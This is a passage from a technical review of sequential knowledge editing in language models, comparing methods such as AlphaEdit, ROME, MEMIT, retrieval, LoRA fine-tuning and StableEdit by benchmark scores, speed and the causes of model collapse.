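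AlphaEdit's results depend heavily on the model and the settings. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, it scored about zero after a long run of edits with every setting the researchers tried. On Llama 3.1 8B, raising one regularization coefficient from 1 to 10 raised its score on edited questions from 37.2 to 66.7. With false facts about well-known subjects instead of zsRE, it scored 30.5 on edited questions and 1.3 on unrelated ones. It also did poorly on events that involve several facts, such as a company's founding in a certain city with a certain chief executive. When the researchers split such events into triples and edited those in, the model answered 14.2% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 53.0% when the original text was in an SCR store.

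### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, which gives it more chances to lose an edited fact. Ren and colleagues tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. After a run of edits, SCR averaged 60.19 over the four tests and AlphaEdit averaged 24.16. These averages have the same problem with unrelated questions, because the unedited model's locality score was 15.5.

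The researchers describe cases in which an edit changed the model's first words but not its conclusion. One edit placed the star Tau Herculis in an invented constellation, "Hornax". The model began with "Hornax", reasoned that this must be the star's name, and answered that the constellation was Hercules. Another edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model wrote "Dagobert?", expressed doubt and settled on Clovis I, which is neither the edited answer nor the true one. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

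With AlphaEdit, general reasoning survived better than the edited facts did. The unedited model averaged 53.5% on five sets of mathematics problems. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit it averaged 53.1%, while 100 edits with ROME, RECT or MEND reduced the average to about zero. So AlphaEdit's weakness on related and unrelated facts didn't come from a general loss of ability, which is a reason to test both factual knowledge and reasoning after editing.

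Combining editing with retrieval did worse than retrieval alone. With the full set of facts in the store, SCR averaged 55.7 over the four tests on the original Llama 3.1 8B. On the model that AlphaEdit had edited, it averaged 48.6, and its score on consequences fell from 46.4 to 26.8. O'Neill and colleagues found something similar with fine-tuning: training a model on one fact after another made it worse at using new facts in its prompt.

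The advantage of editing is faster answers. AlphaEdit took 14.07 seconds to make each edit and then 0.83 seconds to answer a question. SCR stored a fact in almost no time but took 1.75 seconds to answer with 1,000 facts in its store. The edited model saves 0.92 seconds per answer, so it makes up the time spent on one edit after about 16 questions on any subject. A model that answers millions of questions a day would save a lot of time this way, if the answers were equally good.

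### Small changes in weak signals

Ren and colleagues also propose a reason why small edits can do so much damage. A layer's output is a vector with thousands of entries, and it varies a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A shift too small to matter along a direction with a lot of variation can be larger than the entire signal along a direction with very little.

To put a number on this, they recorded the outputs for n = 100,000 samples of text and calculated a singular value σ for each direction. The typical size of the signal in that direction is σ/√n. If an edit shifts the output by c along it, the relative change is

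R = √n · |c| / σ.

In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, σ is about 4,922 in the strongest direction and 0.0000385 in the weakest. Dividing these by √n, which is about 316, gives typical signals of 15.6 and 0.00000012. A shift of 0.1 gives R = 0.006 in the strongest direction and about 820,000 in the weakest. An R above 1 means the edit has changed the signal by more than its typical size.

The argument assumes that a model's signals are this uneven, that one edit changes them little enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay in place for a while. Under these assumptions, R grows in proportion to the number of edits if they all push the same way. The measurements support the first assumption well. With ROME, however, the directions soon stop staying in place, because editing turns them too. The similarity between the ten strongest directions in layer 30 and the original ones,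 where 1 means no change, was 0.97 after ten ROME edits and 0.27 after 20. By 50 edits, the model had lost nearly all its edited facts. With AlphaEdit, the similarity was still 0.96 after the full set of edits.

The researchers call their account a "falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory", and they accept that editing may work under careful constraints. They also don't assume that the weak directions carry anything the model needs. Their figures suggest that R alone can't determine whether a model collapses. A single edit with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME pushed R above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in the layers they examined up to layer 30, yet the model kept answering. MEND pushed R above 1 in at most 14 of 4,096 directions but ruined the model within ten edits.

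Some of those measurements are also hard to interpret. The average shift in layer 30 was 9.00 for each of the first three methods, although they compute different changes. In layer 31, which receives the output of layer 30, the average shift was at most 0.53. Part of the measured shift may therefore not come from the edits.

Over a run of edits, the number of correct answers tended to fall as the median R rose. The rank correlation was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Since damage and R both tend to grow with the number of edits, such a correlation would appear even if something else caused the collapse. How much the strong directions turned fits the difference between ROME and AlphaEdit better than R does.

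### Half a million changes from Wikidata

zsRE is small, and many of its edits are false. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a much larger test, WikiBigEdit, from real changes to Wikidata. They compared successive copies of the graph between February and July 2024 and turned the new and changed triples into 506,035 questions with answers. Five models with about seven or eight billion weights could not answer 82% of them on average.

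Many of these Wikidata "edits" add old facts that nobody had entered before, rather than recording changes in the world. One question, for example, asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. The researchers dropped every case where one subject and relation had several objects. That removes ambiguous questions about people's children, but it may also remove questions about offices whose former holders are still in the graph, such as the mayor of Eastmere.

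Each method received the questions in eight batches, each covering between ten days and a month. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE learned new facts for longer, but by 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen back to that of the unedited model. The two methods that lasted had not been designed for editing.

Retrieval did best. The program stored every question with its answer and placed the two closest matches in the prompt. It was almost always right when a question came back in its stored wording, 78.6% of the time when the question was reworded, and 66.2% of the time when another model had rewritten it in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Answering took at most twice as long, even with the whole collection in the store. But accuracy on reworded questions about earlier batches fell as the store filled with similar entries.

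Retrieval barely helped with questions that combine two new facts. These questions leave out the name that links the facts; one asks who makes the product that podcasts are named after, without mentioning the iPod. The search found both facts for only about 10% of these questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them. GWalk and Panini avoid the search problem by retrieving facts one step at a time.

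Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA also beat the editing methods and added no time per answer. It worked well for roughly the first 100,000 facts and then declined, in some tests to below the level of the unedited model. The decline largely disappeared when the researchers merged the new LoRA weights with the earlier ones after each batch, using an interpolation weight of 0.25. With merging, the model learned less at first but overtook plain fine-tuning after about 100,000 facts, and training on later batches sometimes improved answers about earlier batches.

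This result looks much better than the one O'Neill and colleagues got when they trained in twenty facts one at a time. The two results are compatible, because each batch here contained between 27,000 and 122,000 facts and training went through all of them ten times. The model therefore learned most of the facts in mixed order, as in replay. Training in large batches suits a developer who updates a model once a month, but not one who needs each correction to take effect immediately.

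### Editing as if all the facts had arrived together

Liu, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) that collapse is avoidable and comes from the way editors apply a series of edits. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after making about 2,000 edits one by one, but the model kept working when the same kind of method made 10,000 edits in a single calculation. McCloskey and Cohen saw the same contrast in 1989 in a network that forgot one list while learning another but could hold both if it learned them together.

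The methods differ in what each update takes into account. Plain MEMIT protects the model's original facts but keeps no record of earlier edits. AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits. The new method does the same and also subtracts what earlier edits have already contributed to the answer being edited. Each update then leaves the weights exactly as they would be if all the edits so far had been calculated together. To do this, the program stores the original weights and one running matrix that sums up all the keys. The matrix stays the same size however many edits it covers.

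A memory with one weight shows the worst case for each approach. Every edit has the key 1 and asks for an answer 1 higher than the original model's, and the old facts count as much as one edit. With no record of earlier edits, each update adds 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the update protects earlier keys, edit number t adds 1/(t + 1). A single calculation with all t edits gives a total change of t/(t + 1). The total changes are:

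| Edits | No record of earlier edits | Earlier keys protected | All edits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 0.9999 |

The right total is 1. The first two methods overshoot because they keep adding to a correction that the memory has already received. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits with the first method and to the logarithm of that number with the second, but stay below a fixed limit with the third. These are upper limits, and real edits with different keys usually do less damage. The proofs also assume that the size of each correction stays bounded, which is no longer true once a model is close to collapse.

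They tested the method with 10,000 edits, made one at a time. For the version based on MEMIT, in Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Test | Counterfact, 1,000 edits | Counterfact, 10,000 edits | zsRE, 1,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited questions | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Reworded questions | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Unrelated questions | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
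| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

Scores on three tests of language understanding also changed little. The size of the weights in the first edited layer rose from 170 to 212 on Counterfact, but each further thousand edits added about as much as the previous thousand, or less. When MEMIT protected earlier keys without the extra correction, the model's weights grew rapidly at around 6,000 edits, and its accuracy fell at the same point.

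This is strong evidence that 10,000 edits don't necessarily destroy a model, but much weaker evidence that they leave other facts unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe locality as keeping the original output for unrelated questions. If the locality score measures that directly, about nine in ten of those outputs had changed on Counterfact after only 1,000 edits. The main experiments also don't test the consequences of the new facts. The exact match with a single calculation holds only when the program edits one layer or treats several layers independently, whereas MEMIT normally lets a change in one layer affect the next.

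### Removing what the edits have in common

Another group of methods keeps edits apart by adjusting the corrections. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced why UltraEdit and RLEdit keep working over long runs of edits to a step they share, which the paper calls lifelong normalization. For each edit, the program computes a gradient, which is the direction in which the layer's output should move. It subtracts the average of all gradients so far and divides by their spread. It then uses the result to compute the change to the weights, with a penalty on large changes.

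Suppose the average gradient so far is (5, 5), and two new edits have the gradients (6, 5) and (5, 6). These point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 60/61, or 0.98, so each edit would strongly affect the other. Lifelong normalization subtracts the average before each change, which leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), and these are perpendicular. Palit and colleagues found a similar common shift behind much of the forgetting in fine-tuning, and they restored old facts by removing it afterwards.

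The average becomes more accurate as edits accumulate. That would explain the odd finding that later edits succeeded more often when the model had gone through the earlier ones than when editing started halfway. Ma and colleagues prove that the changes stay bounded and interfere less and less, assuming the gradients' average and spread stabilize over time. Their method, StableEdit, adds a fuller form of rescaling and a few practice edits at the start to get a good first estimate.

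They ran it for 20,000 edits on most data sets, 500,000 on WikiBigEdit and two million on a set called UltraEditBench. For Llama 3 8B on WikiBigEdit, the scores were:

| Test | Unedited model | After 500,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edited questions | 24.9 | 72.4 |
| Reworded questions | 35.5 | 66.9 |
| Questions in another voice | 32.7 | 60.4 |
| Unrelated questions | 38.9 | 53.8 |

The edited model's scores on five language tasks also stayed close to the original's through 30,000 edits. An edit took 0.10 seconds, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit on the same model, so changing weights doesn't have to take as long as Ren and colleagues measured.

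The scores in the two papers can't be compared directly. Unedited models got between 27% and 44% on zsRE in these tests, against about 3% in Ren and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the marking here was much more lenient. The score for unrelated questions rose by 15 points during editing, so it can't measure how many answers stayed the same. An edited model could raise it by learning more facts, or just by learning the usual form of the answers.

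Questions that combine two facts improved only a little. In a shorter run on Mistral 7B, StableEdit scored 78.9 on the edited facts but 37.2 on these questions, so most of what the model had learned about single facts did not carry over to questions that needed two of them. Without normalization, StableEdit scored 29.9 on the two-fact questions, and its edits had almost no effect, since its other scores were the same as the unedited model's.

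The main experiments on StableEdit and the batch-equivalent method don't test whether an edited model chooses the new answer over the old one. When Gu and colleagues ran that test on RLEdit and on UltraEdit, which StableEdit extends, the models chose the new answer less than half the time. Normalization brings stability, but that doesn't mean an edit has replaced the old answer.
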